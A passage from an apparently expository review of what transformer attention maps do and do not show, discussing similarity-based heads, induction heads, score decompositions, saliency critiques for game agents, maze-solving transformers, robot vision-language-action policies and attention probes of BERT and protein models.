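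The model behind the train picture has a causal mask and an architecture like GPT-2's. It predicts the labels of images instead of the next token, so the proof does not cover it directly. Still, each image can affect only the predictions for later images, and there is no particular reason to expect the model's matrices to be symmetric.

### The best case for similarity

There are settings in which attention to similar inputs is the right strategy, and in which one can prove that training finds it. Collins and colleagues study a single head whose context consists of points $x_i$, each with a noisy value $z_i$ of some unknown function. The head has to predict the function's value at a new point $x$. The function changes from one sequence to the next, so the head cannot memorise it. They fix the value matrix so that the head returns an average of the known values:

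$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i e^{x_i^\top Mx}\,z_i}{\sum_i e^{x_i^\top Mx}}$$

This closely resembles an estimator that Nadaraya and Watson proposed independently in 1964. Their method also predicts an unknown value by averaging known ones, and its weights depend on the distance between the points through a function called a kernel. To see the connection, let $M$ be a positive number $w$ times the identity. Then

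$$e^{w\,x_i\cdot x}=e^{w\|x\|^2/2}\;e^{w\|x_i\|^2/2}\;e^{-w\|x_i-x\|^2/2}$$

The factor that depends only on $x$ is common to all the weights, so it cancels. If all the $x_i$ have the same length, the next factor cancels too, leaving a bell-shaped function of the distance between $x_i$ and $x$. Softmax attention with this $M$ is therefore exactly a Nadaraya–Watson estimator when the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere. If the lengths differ, longer keys get extra weight, as (5, 0) did.

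The number $w$ sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance. On a sphere of radius 1, a context point at an angle of 60 degrees to the query gets 61% of the weight that an exact copy of the query would get if $w$ is 1, but only 0.7% if $w$ is 10. Collins and colleagues call the region that gets appreciable weight the attention window. A narrow window uses only close neighbours, whose values should be nearly right, but it averages away little of the noise. Widening the window removes more noise but brings in values from places where the function may be quite different.

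They prove that the best window depends on this trade-off. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the functions can change, $n$ the number of context points, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise and $p$ the number of input dimensions. For one family of functions, the optimal $w$ lies, up to constants, between $(nL^2/\sigma^2)^{1/(p+2)}$ and $(nL^2/\sigma^2)^{2/(p+2)}$. In five dimensions, making the functions vary ten times as fast multiplies the lower bound by about 1.9 and the upper bound by about 3.7. If the functions are constant, the best $M$ is zero, and the head gives every point the same weight.

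The weight between two inputs thus depends on how fast the training functions varied, as well as on how close the inputs are. Collins and colleagues tested heads on cosine functions after training them on other functions. A head trained on straight-line functions with the same maximum rate of change as the test cosines did well. Heads trained on cosines that varied ten times as fast or a tenth as fast did badly, even though they had trained on the right kind of function.

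Collins and colleagues also prove that a head can learn which differences between inputs to ignore. If the functions are linear and depend on only a few directions in the input, the optimal $M$ is a multiple of the projection onto those directions, like the matrix that kept the vehicle coordinate and dropped colour. This holds even if the irrelevant directions account for most of the variation, so the head may give its highest weights to inputs that look quite different overall.

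The proof covers only symmetric matrices, which rules out one-way comparisons from the start, and it assumes either no noise or a context of just two points. The experiments are less restrictive. The query and key parts were trained separately, with 50 noisy context points and two relevant directions out of ten, and the heads found the relevant directions for linear, quadratic and cosine functions.

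*How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related conclusion about classification. Each input is the sum of one relevant pattern and a smaller amount of one irrelevant pattern. Each task labels one relevant pattern +1 and another −1, and the model has to classify a new input, the query, after seeing labelled examples. The paper proves that after training, a transformer with one layer and one head places nearly all of the query's attention on examples that share its relevant pattern. The weight on all other examples shrinks towards zero as the number of relevant patterns grows. The rest of the network then uses the labels of the matching examples to classify the query.

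This similarity claim has a proof, but the proof depends heavily on its assumptions. The patterns are all at right angles to one another and have the same length, so no pattern partly resembles another. The query and key matrices also start as a small number $\delta$ times the identity on the input features, so $M$ starts as $\delta^2$ times the identity. The head therefore compares inputs by their plain dot product before training begins. With the largest allowed $\delta$, 0.2, and patterns of length 3, as in the experiments, an example with the query's relevant pattern starts with a score about 0.36 higher than one without it, which already gives it 1.4 times the weight. Training amplifies a preference for similar inputs that the initial matrices already produce, and the proof does not establish that a head with random initial matrices would acquire this preference.

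Li and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 with three layers and two heads per layer, and its errors on new tasks fitted their predictions. But they examined attention patterns only in the one-layer model.

A deep model differs from both settings. Collins and colleagues note that multiple layers are hard to analyse because the inputs change from one layer to the next. A deep model also has many heads, which can divide the work. In both proofs, the context includes labels, and similar examples are worth attending to because their labels are probably right for the query. For the picture of the train in *Context is Environment*, the context images have no labels. A head could still gain something from images that resemble the query, but neither proof gives a reason to expect this.

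### A matrix that someone has read in full

In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) worked out the entire comparison from the trained weights of a small model. They gave a transformer a two-word command, such as "red cylinder", and a grid of 36 cells containing coloured shapes, and it had to pick the cell that the command described. A model with one layer and one head always picked the right cell, including for combinations of colour and shape held out of training, though for one group of these combinations the researchers first had to modify the training data.

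The vocabulary is small enough to compute the dot product of query and key for every pair of tokens. Sikarwar and colleagues showed these numbers as a matrix, with queries as rows and keys as columns. The row for a cell with a red cylinder has high values in the columns for the words "red" and "cylinder". Of those two columns, the row for a blue cylinder is high only in "cylinder", and the row for a green square is high in neither. Each match adds to the cell's final score, so the cell with two matches scores highest. Sikarwar and colleagues then built a cleaner matrix by hand on the same principle, and it solved the task perfectly.

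The match here is between a word and an attribute of an object. This is a kind of similarity, but a picture of a cylinder and the word "cylinder" are similar only in what they stand for. The result also depends on an input format that lists each object's colour and shape separately, whereas Sikarwar and colleagues acknowledge that natural images mix such attributes together.

Even in this model, a higher weight does not always mean a better match. Suppose there are 38 tokens, and the exponential of the score is 36 for a matching word and 1 for every other token. The cell with a red circle then gives the word "red" a weight of 36/73, or 0.49. The correct cell, which has a red cylinder, gives "red" and "cylinder" 36/108 each, or 0.33. "Red" gets less weight from the correct cell because the attention is split between two matching words. Only the total weight on both words is higher for the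 correct cell, at 0.67 against 0.51.

### Heads that attend to something else

In *HyperTransformer*, Zhmoginov, Sandler and Vladymyrov (2022) trained a transformer that receives a few labelled images and produces the weights of a small image classifier. For each class, the transformer has a token that collects what the classifier needs to recognise that class. When they plotted the attention map of a trained model with one layer and one head, the token for each class attended to all the images except those of its class. This is almost the opposite of the expected behaviour, in which the token attends to the images of its own class and averages their features. Zhmoginov and colleagues show that an attention layer could do the latter.

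Zhmoginov and colleagues hypothesize that the model averages the features of the other classes and then inverts the result. This works if the features average to zero over all classes and each class has the same number of images. With five classes, the average for one class is then minus four times the average for the other four. For example, if the class averages for some feature are 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3, the last four have an average of −1, and multiplying this by −4 recovers the 4. Whatever the reason for the pattern, anyone who assumed that high weights indicate class membership would have assigned every image to the wrong classes. The layer had only one head, so no other head in it could have been giving high weights to images of the same class.

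Language models contain heads whose attention has little to do with similarity. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. Its $M$ uses the part of each vector that encodes position, and matches each position with the one before. The attention map shows a bright stripe just below the diagonal, which looks much the same for any text. Neighbouring words often belong together, so a reader who looks at a few cells may still find sensible relations in them. In images, a head that attends purely by position will often seem to pick out similar patches, because neighbouring patches tend to have similar colours and textures.

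An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Suppose a text contains "Marta Kowal" and later "Marta" again. At the second "Marta", the head attends to "Kowal" and can copy it as a prediction of the next word. The attention map shows a high weight from the second "Marta" to "Kowal", although the two words need not be similar.

Elhage and colleagues, whose account of the residual stream appeared earlier, traced this behaviour to two heads that work together across layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about "Marta" into the vector at the position of "Kowal". That vector now has a part for the current word and a part for the word before it. The induction head compares the current word of the query's token with the previous word of the key's token. Writing $I$ for an identity matrix that covers one of these parts, a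 simplified version of its matrix is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&I\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the matrix from the verb and noun example, with blocks in place of single numbers. The head matches "Marta" with a copy of "Marta" that an earlier head placed at the position of "Kowal", but the map labels that position only as "Kowal". A head that looks for similar words would most likely choose the first "Marta", but this head gives it a low score because the word before it was not "Marta".

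### Splitting a score into reasons

A high attention weight can have many different causes, so researchers have tried to divide the score into parts and see which parts made it high. They have recently made some progress.

For image transformers, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates what a patch contains from where it is. The method averages the token vectors at each position over many images. The position part is this average minus the overall average, and the content part is a token's vector in an individual image minus the average for its position. The attention score then splits into interactions between content and content, content and position, and position and position. As a check, a patch's location was predicted from the content part alone, and the predictions were no better than chance.

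The study applied this to 5,000 photographs and two 12-layer models. One had learned from labelled images and the other, DINOv2, from unlabelled ones. In both, interactions between content and content made up the largest part of the scores, followed by those between content and position. Individual heads specialised, however, and some relied mainly on position.

This weakens the worry that image maps mostly reflect position, at least for a typical head in these two models. It is not direct evidence that attention reflects similarity, because two patches can interact through their content without having similar content. The study's examples include links between a part of an object and the whole. In the decomposition, $u_i$ might respond to a dog's ear and $v_i$ to its body.

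Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, ask which feature produced a match between a query and a key. They choose a feature in advance and collect many query-key pairs that agree on it and many that don't, keeping other factors the same as far as possible. They then average the table of products $qk^\top$ for each group. The difference between the two averages isolates the directions in which agreement on that feature raises the score. In small models with features they had built in, the method recovered those features correctly as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep them apart; otherwise, the head mixed them together.

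They then applied the method to two language models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one experiment, they studied heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as the fruits in a list that also contains animals and vehicles. In Llama, each of five categories corresponded to a single direction, and queries and keys for the same category lined up. When Lee and colleagues swapped the category parts of two keys, so that a fruit's key carried an animal's category and vice versa, much of the attention moved from one item to the other. Swapping random parts of the same size had far less effect.

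There is therefore good evidence that a shared category causes high weights in these heads. The researchers defined the categories beforehand, then changed them to see what happened, which provides the kind of evidence that a claim about similarity needs. However, they chose the three heads that attended most selectively to the requested items, so the result does not indicate how common such heads are.

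In another experiment, each prompt placed objects in lettered boxes and ended with a question such as which box holds the jam. Some heads attend from the end of the question to the letter of the correct box. Lee and colleagues found that one part of the score in these heads depended on the object's identity, such as jam, and another on its place in the list, such as second. Exchanging either part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. A map would show one bright cell in each case. In one example, the part for list order favoured one wrong box and the part for identity favoured another, which would have been easy to miss in the weights after the softmax.

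The method can only find features that someone thought to look for. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead breaks the query and key matrices into simpler components, so that each score becomes a sum over pairs of components. Lee and colleagues warn that a decomposition without features chosen in advance may be hard to interpret, since several components could direct attention to the same token. Their own features also leave part of the score unexplained. In the category experiment, some of the attention stayed on the original item after the exchange, so those heads must respond to something besides the category.

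## Do maps show that an agent has learned what matters in its world?

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, for example by playing a game or controlling a robot. The environment might be a maze or a kitchen counter. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. A feature claim about an agent might be that its map picks out the ball it has to hit. Researchers can test such a claim more directly than one about photographs, because they can rearrange the environment and let the agent act in it again.

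### Forty-six claims about video games

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that researchers rarely backed their interpretations of an agent's heatmaps with experiments. They searched 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Eleven of the papers used heatmaps to explain an agent's behaviour, and together they made 46 claims. All 46 took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

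Two of those three come from Annasamy and Sycara (2019), who altered the games. They suspected that an agent had memorised its routes through Ms. Pac-Man, so they placed an extra pellet beside a route it knew. The agent kept to its old route and left the pellet uneaten. In Space Invaders they turned a triangle of enemy ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the third case, Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) suspected that an agent steering a submarine had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They ran more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

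Nine of the 46 claims rested on attention maps, and none of these came with a test. For example, Nikulin and colleagues (2019) noted that attention in the game Breakout moved to the end of a tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete. They took this to suggest that the model treated shooting the ball through the tunnel as a good strategy. The map may support the observation that attention moved this way, but it can't establish that the model treated the shot as a good strategy.

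Some claims are so vague that it is hard to think of a test for them. For example, Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could disprove the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. They recommend stating such claims in a fixed form: certain things are highlighted, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. This form is useful because it separates the highlighting from the representation and behaviour that people infer from it.

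### Moving the tunnel

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Trained agents often open a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball reach the top layers, and heatmaps of these agents can be bright around the tunnel. One possible explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that, if so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when they moved it sideways.

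They used a version of the game that let them set the position of every object. Moving the bricks this way produces a state that the agent could in principle encounter. Most saliency methods instead alter pixels, for example by blurring a small region, which produces pictures that the game could never show.

The highlighting did not follow the tunnel. It weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but the original pattern did not return. They conclude that the highlighting around the tunnel depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

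This is stronger evidence against using the map to show that the agent aims at tunnels than against the idea that it does. The experiment measured highlighting, not where the agent sent the ball after each change. An agent could conceivably aim at tunnels everywhere even though its heatmap varied from place to place.

A second experiment suggests that an agent's behaviour can change while the highlighting stays almost the same. In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as bright in the maps as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the score display in four ways, such as freezing the score or replacing it with a random number every few steps. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, typically because it died early, but the highlighting on the score hardly changed. For one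 type of map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting was never above 0.28. The maps therefore correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but they did not show how the agent was using it.

Enemies near the player also seemed brighter to the researchers than distant ones. One of their three types of map gave this some support during ordinary play, where the correlations between distance and brightness ranged from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. The original correlation may have come from something else that tends to happen when enemies are near.

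All of these were saliency maps of a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over an image and has no attention heads. The results may not hold for a transformer, and an attention head might well follow a tunnel across the screen. But the inference from a bright region to a learned concept, and then to a strategy, is the same for both kinds of map. An attention map is arguably weaker evidence, since a saliency map at least measures something about the output.

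### Looking where a monkey looks

People who interpret these maps often describe attention as if it were eyesight. Yang and colleagues (2018), for example, say their Ms. Pac-Man agent has a left gaze and a right gaze. Researchers have also compared a model's attention with where living players look, and found that the attention of a Pac-Man model resembled the gaze of monkeys playing the game.

A match like this is better evidence than an impression that a map looks sensible, because the monkeys' gaze is independent of the model. If we assume that the monkeys look at what matters, the match gives some support to a feature claim. But the map and the gaze could agree for simple reasons. Most of what is urgent at any moment is near Pac-Man, so a map that just marked everything close to him would probably match the monkeys' gaze quite well. The agreement is informative to the extent that it exceeds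 what such a crude map achieves.

An attention map's resemblance to an animal's gaze doesn't show that the model uses what it attends to. A monkey sees fine detail only near the point where it is looking, so its gaze limits what it can know. A transformer usually receives the whole screen at once, so the attention in one map doesn't limit what it can know in the same way. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this resemblance makes the map more plausible as an explanation without making it faithful.

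### From an attention pattern to a map of a maze

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for reading an agent's attention, in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They trained small transformers to solve mazes presented as text. Every square has its own token. Each opening between two neighbouring squares is written as the first square, a connecting symbol, the second square and a semicolon, and the openings come in random order. The text then gives the start and the target, and the model writes the path one square at a time. The mazes have no loops, so only one path is correct.

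The researchers studied two six-layer models, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Stan has eight heads per layer and solves 96.6% of mazes, while Terry has four and solves 94.3%. To encode position, Stan uses a separate learned vector for each place in the sequence, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position.

The investigation began with attention maps. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to the tokens one or three places back, which are the two squares that the opening connects. This suggested that the heads gather each opening into a single position, where later layers can use it. If we colour the maze like a chessboard, one of Stan's heads attends more to squares of one colour and another attends more to squares of the other. Neighbouring squares always have opposite colours,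 so the two heads can collect both ends of any opening.

In Stan, each semicolon gathers the squares of its own opening only for about the first 25 openings. After about the hundredth token, Stan's heads attend five and seven places back instead, so each semicolon gathers the squares of the previous opening. The first part of the map doesn't show this change.

Attention weights don't show what these heads pass on, so Spies and colleagues multiplied each square's token by the matrices that determine a head's output. In Stan, the heads produced large vectors for the squares they tended to attend to and small ones for the others, giving the same chessboard pattern. The dot products between the semicolon's query and the squares' keys also had this pattern. Terry's matrices gave a much less regular pattern.

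They then studied the models without relying on the heads, by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream just after the first layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large set. Replacing the original vectors with its reconstructions did not change the models' behaviour, which suggests that the features captured the information the models needed. The researchers then looked at the semicolons for features that predicted whether a particular opening was present. Terry had a single feature for each opening, while Stan used two, one specific to the opening and one that was active for openings in general.

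The two lines of evidence agreed for Stan, where the features matched the vectors that the heads write, but only after the researchers allowed for the general feature with a coefficient chosen to make the match as close as possible. A patching experiment needed fewer assumptions. The researchers replaced a head's output at a semicolon with its average over 500 mazes that lacked the opening, and measured the effect on the opening's feature. In Stan, the heads affected the features of the openings that their attention patterns had suggested. Patching also had noticeable effects in Terry, but different heads were not clearly responsible for different openings.

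Finally, the researchers switched features on and off and let the models solve the maze. When they turned on Terry's feature for an opening that did not exist, Terry could write a path through the wall. Across 200 examples for each opening, switching features on generally worked better than switching them off. In Stan, adding an opening worked in 35% of cases and removing one never did. We can conclude little from the failed removals, because those mazes contained more openings than Stan had seen in training, and it could not solve them even without the intervention.

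Attention maps usually have far less supporting evidence than this. The map suggested the hypothesis, the matrices and features helped refine it, and the changed paths gave evidence that Stan uses those features. Patching measured the heads' effect on features, and switching measured the features' effect on paths, so the link from heads to paths still has two stages. The 35% success rate also means that Stan may represent the maze in other ways.

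A model with tidier attention maps can have a less tidy representation of its world. Terry had cleaner features than Stan, with one for each opening, even though Terry's heads were harder to interpret. Stan's heads divided the squares neatly between them, and someone who had only the maps would probably have guessed that Stan had the tidier representation of the maze. The mazes were also an unusually favourable setting. The text listed every opening explicitly and put a semicolon after it, which gave the model an obvious place to store the information and the researchers an obvious place to look.

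### Bright spots on robot arms

Robots have no such list of what their world contains. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Researchers often train and test them on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer.

In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train such a policy with the help of a second model that predicts the outcomes of actions, including failures. Average success on LIBERO rises from 96.5% to 98.4%. They overlay the attention from action tokens to image patches on the camera image to show how the training reshapes the policy's representation. The bright spot falls on the object the robot is handling, and they say this demonstrates that attention ties the policy's decisions to the regions of contact rather than the background.

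The figure colours only the top 3% to 10% of the attention mass, and much of the rest could be on the background. Liu and colleagues also describe maps only from the finished policy, but showing what the training changed would require comparing them with maps from before training. Their better evidence for the method is that success rates fell when they removed training stages one at a time and when they replaced the training signal with alternatives.

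In *LaST-R1*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) do compare maps from two policies. Their full policy produces a few internal vectors before each action, which they call latent reasoning, and reaches 99.9% on LIBERO. A simpler version that goes straight to actions reaches 95.2%. They show maps for four runs, made by applying Grad-CAM, the gradient-based method mentioned earlier, to the attention weights. The simpler policy's maps look scattered or stay near the gripper, while the full policy's maps move from the object to the place where it belongs. Chen and colleagues take this to confirm that their training aligns the policy's "internal visual cognition" with what the robot does, and cite the maps as further evidence that latent reasoning improves physical understanding.

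Four runs are a small sample, and a more successful policy could have better-looking maps because its success changes what it sees. A robot carrying a bowl to a plate sees a different scene from one still trying to grasp the bowl. If each policy's maps come from its own run, some of the difference between them may be a result of success instead of its cause. Showing both policies the same sequence of images would remove this problem. Neither paper altered the attention in its maps to see whether the robot's actions changed.

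### Measuring where a robot policy attends

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, using attention measurements and interventions instead of a handful of pictures. They measured attention on LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks, most with two steps. The results below are for LIBERO-10 unless stated otherwise.

Shi and colleagues used the simulator's record of which pixels belong to the robot and which to the task objects to calculate how much of the attention to the image fell on either. The share was 0.59 for OpenVLA and 0.63 for π0.5. The single brightest patch was on the robot or a task object in 96% of steps for OpenVLA and 63% for π0.5. π0.5 looks slightly better grounded by the first measure, but OpenVLA looks much better by the second because it concentrates its attention more.

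Whether 0.63 is a high score depends on how much of the image the robot and objects cover. Attention spread evenly over the image would give a score equal to that share, so 0.63 would be impressive if they covered a tenth of the image and unremarkable if they covered half. Shi and colleagues don't report this baseline alongside their scores.

The same difficulty affects their third measure. They took the brightest 10% of patches and divided the number inside a region by the total number in the region, the bright set or both. Task objects alone scored 0.150 for OpenVLA and 0.138 for π0.5. Including the robot raised the scores to 0.197 and 0.223, and Shi and colleagues infer that attention goes to the whole area where robot and object interact. But larger regions tend to score higher anyway. If the bright patches fell at random, a region covering 5% of the image would score about 0.03 and one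 covering 30% about 0.08. The measured scores are well above these illustrative values, but the increase from adding the robot may have little to do with what the policy has learned.

Shi and colleagues also found that attention changes over time. In the task "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it", π0.5 attends more to the stove in the first half of a run and more to the pot in the second. They conclude that the policy implicitly encodes the order of the steps. But the gripper also moves from the stove to the pot, and their own scores show that it attracts a good deal of attention. A policy that attended to whatever was near the gripper would produce much the same shift.

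### Blocking the robot's attention

To find out what the policies use, Shi and colleagues ran attention knockouts, in which they stopped the tokens that produce actions from attending to the image or to parts of the text in every layer, and counted how often the robot still succeeded. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-10 in per cent, from 200 runs per setting. π0.5's prompt consists of the instruction, while OpenVLA's puts the instruction inside a fixed question. The marker tokens are a start token and a line break for π0.5, and only a line break for OpenVLA.

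| Blocked while the policy chooses actions | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.5 | 58.0 |
| Image | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| All text | 39.0 | 0.0 |
| Words of the prompt only | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| Marker tokens only | 57.5 | 53.5 |

Both policies clearly need to attend to the image, so the use claim holds in a crude form. They differ in how much they need to attend to the text, which one would not expect from the localisation scores. OpenVLA fails completely when its action tokens cannot attend to the prompt, but π0.5 loses only 7.5 points.

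Results from another set of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, suggest that π0.5 does use its instruction. The ten tasks share one scene, so a robot can't tell from the picture alone which of them to do. When Shi and colleagues blocked all text while π0.5 chose its actions, it succeeded 96.5% of the time, compared with 96.0% normally. But π0.5 also lets image and text tokens attend to each other before it chooses an action. When the researchers blocked this earlier exchange, success fell to 11.5%, about what a robot would score if it did the same task every time. The image tokens probably absorb the instruction early on and pass it to the action tokens. If so, a bright patch on a bowl may mean that the action tokens are getting information about the instruction as well as the bowl.

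Blocking the two marker tokens hurt π0.5 more than blocking the instruction did. The start token is an attention sink that receives 28% to 45% of the attention from various groups of tokens. Redistributing that much attention may itself cause some of the damage.

In π0.5, the amount of attention to the image was a fair guide to where in the network the image mattered. Attention from the action tokens to the image was strongest around layer 14 of 18, counting from zero, near where knockouts that blocked the image did the most harm. At the worst point, blocking it in a narrow range of layers cut success to 4%.

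### Hiding parts of the picture

Knocking out the whole image can't show whether the bright regions matter more than the rest, so Shi and colleagues filled individual regions of the camera picture with background colour. The next table compares each region's share of the image attention with the success rate when that region was filled. The shares add up to more than the totals given earlier for OpenVLA, probably because a patch can overlap two regions. π0.5's baseline success rate is 75.0% in this experiment and 93.5% in the last one, so the numbers are comparable only within each table.

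| Region | π0.5: share of attention | π0.5: success when hidden | OpenVLA: share of attention | OpenVLA: success when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task objects | 0.26 | 0.0 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| Gripper | 0.18 | 8.4 | 0.20 | 10.7 |
| Rest of the robot | 0.19 | 52.6 | 0.26 | 10.0 |
| Nothing hidden | | 75.0 | | 54.3 |

In π0.5, the gripper and the rest of the robot get almost the same share of attention. Hiding the gripper nearly always makes the robot fail, but hiding the rest of the robot still leaves a success rate above 50%. The gripper is probably smaller, which would make its patches brighter on the map, so ranking the two by brightness instead of total attention might have given the correct order. OpenVLA depends heavily on seeing the whole robot, and it also gives the rest of the robot a larger share of attention than π0.5 does. This difference in attention matches the difference in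 dependence, though with only two policies the match could easily be chance.

We learn little about attention when a robot fails because it can't see the object it has to pick up, since that is hardly surprising. The background result is more useful because researchers often praise a map for avoiding the background. Blacking out everything except the robot and task objects reduced π0.5's success rate from 75.0% to 41.0% and OpenVLA's from 54.3% to 26.3%. Covering the same area with a coarse mosaic lowered success less, to 57.8% and 48.0%. Some of the drop from the black mask may therefore come from showing the policy an image unlike any it has seen, which is the objection Atrey and colleagues raised to altering pixels. Even so, these policies seem to make some use of the scene's layout.

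### Changing the instruction

A robot that has learned what matters in its world should also change what it does when someone asks for something else. Shi and colleagues tested this by replacing an object in seven of the LIBERO-10 instructions. They report these success rates, in per cent:

| Change to the instruction | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato sauce → ketchup | 55 | 60 |
| Butter → milk | 100 | 90 |
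| Moka pot → frying pan | 75 | 30 |
| Black bowl → white bottle | 90 | 30 |
| White mug, yellow and white mug → red mug, yellow mug | 80 | 70 |
| Book → mug | 90 | 30 |
| White mug → red mug | 75 | 100 |

The table does not specify whether "success" after an edit means completing the old task or the new one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the edits do not consistently redirect the robot and that it often remains biased towards the original task. That conclusion fits the numbers if success still means completing the old task. A score of 60% when the robot is asked for ketchup would then mean that it still fetched the tomato sauce in 60% of trials. The three drops to 30% would then show that the words have some influence, but not that the robot followed the new instruction.

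They summarise the results as strong visual grounding with weak control by language. The policies attend to relevant parts of the scene but often fail to respond to small changes in the instruction. A heatmap of the ketchup run might look excellent, with a bright spot on the bottle in the gripper, even though it is the wrong bottle.

*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports an even starker failure to follow instructions. The researchers combined familiar actions with objects from one LIBERO-Goal scene to make new instructions, of which 24 were feasible. They tested four policies, including OpenVLA and π0.5, and none completed any of the 24. In 17 cases, OpenVLA carried out a task from its training instead. The same four policies succeeded in 48% to 92% of runs when the researchers only reworded the original tasks. What the policies had learned about the scene did not enable them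 to do something new with the same objects.

### Attention as an alarm

Darwish and colleagues nevertheless used the policies' attention to monitor the robot. They weighted the attention by its influence on the predicted action, then totaled it separately for the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects and the gripper. They recorded how these four totals changed during a successful run and compared each new run with that record, allowing for differences in speed. If the new run deviated too far for three seconds, the monitor stopped the robot.

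On reworded versions of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, the monitor stopped between 87% and 100% of failing runs, depending on the policy. The median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second run. The monitor wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful runs, close to the 5% the researchers aimed for when they set the threshold. They needed no examples of failure to set it.

This is good evidence for a pattern claim, since attention differs between successful and failing runs regularly enough to predict the outcome. The explanation claim, that robots fail because they attend to the wrong place, needs more evidence. An arm that misses its target ends up in an unusual position, which may change the attention to the gripper and objects. The alarm would work whether the change in attention caused the failure or resulted from it. To test whether attention causes the failure, someone would have to redirect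 it during a failing run and see whether the robot recovers.

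## How well do attention maps recover a structure that is already known?

Researchers can sometimes compare an attention map with a structure that linguists or biologists have already worked out without using the model. Some maps match the known structure very well. How much a good match means depends on how well a much simpler method would have done, and in one recent case the simpler method did far better than the map.

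### Grammar in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested the 144 attention heads of the smaller BERT model on newspaper sentences that linguists had annotated with grammatical relations. In "she read the book", "book" is the direct object of "read", and "the" is the determiner of "book". For each word, they took the other word with the most attention as the head's guess, and counted how often the guess matched the annotation. The test involves no training, so a good score can't come from a classifier that learned grammar on its own.

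Some relations are easy to guess from word order. A determiner often comes just before its noun, so guessing that the next word is the noun is right about half the time. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed offset, a rule that always picks the word the same number of places away. The table gives some of their accuracy results in per cent.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
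|---|---|---|
| Direct object ("read the *book*") | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Determiner ("*the* book") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Object of a preposition ("on the *table*") | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject ("*she* read") | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Particle ("pick *up*") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Noun before a noun ("*stock* market") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The 86.8% for direct objects is more impressive than the 99.1% for particles, because a particle almost always comes right after its verb. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head is no better than picking the next word. Still, this head seems to do more than attend to the next word, because it also finds the verb for 82.5% of passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was sold", compared with 40.5% for the best fixed offset.

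No single head covers grammar as a whole, so Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier, or probe, to combine all 144 heads. Using attention weights alone, the probe correctly identified which word a given word depends on in 61% of cases. Adding word vectors raised this to 77%. A classifier with word vectors and the distances between words, but no attention, scored 58%, so attention adds a good deal of information that the words and their positions don't easily provide. Training matters too, because the probe with word vectors scored only 30% on the attention of a BERT whose weights were random apart from its input embeddings.

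### Which parts of a protein touch

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds, so amino acids far apart along it can end up touching. Biologists have measured the folded shapes of many proteins and can list these contacts. A protein language model treats the chain as a sentence, with one token per amino acid. It is trained to fill in hidden amino acids, without any data on folded shapes.

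Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, measured how often attention weights above 0.3 in five protein language models linked amino acids that are in contact in the folded protein. In each model's best head, between 44.5% and 63.2% did, compared with 1.3% of all amino acid pairs. The result held when compared with shuffled attention weights and after correcting for the number of heads searched. A plausible reason is that amino acids in contact constrain each other, so attending to one helps predict the other.

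The 1.3% baseline is easy to beat. Contacts are more common between amino acids that are fairly close along the chain, so a head that favoured those pairs would exceed 1.3% without any information about the protein's shape. It probably couldn't reach 63% this way, but a baseline that accounts for distance along the chain would show whether it could.

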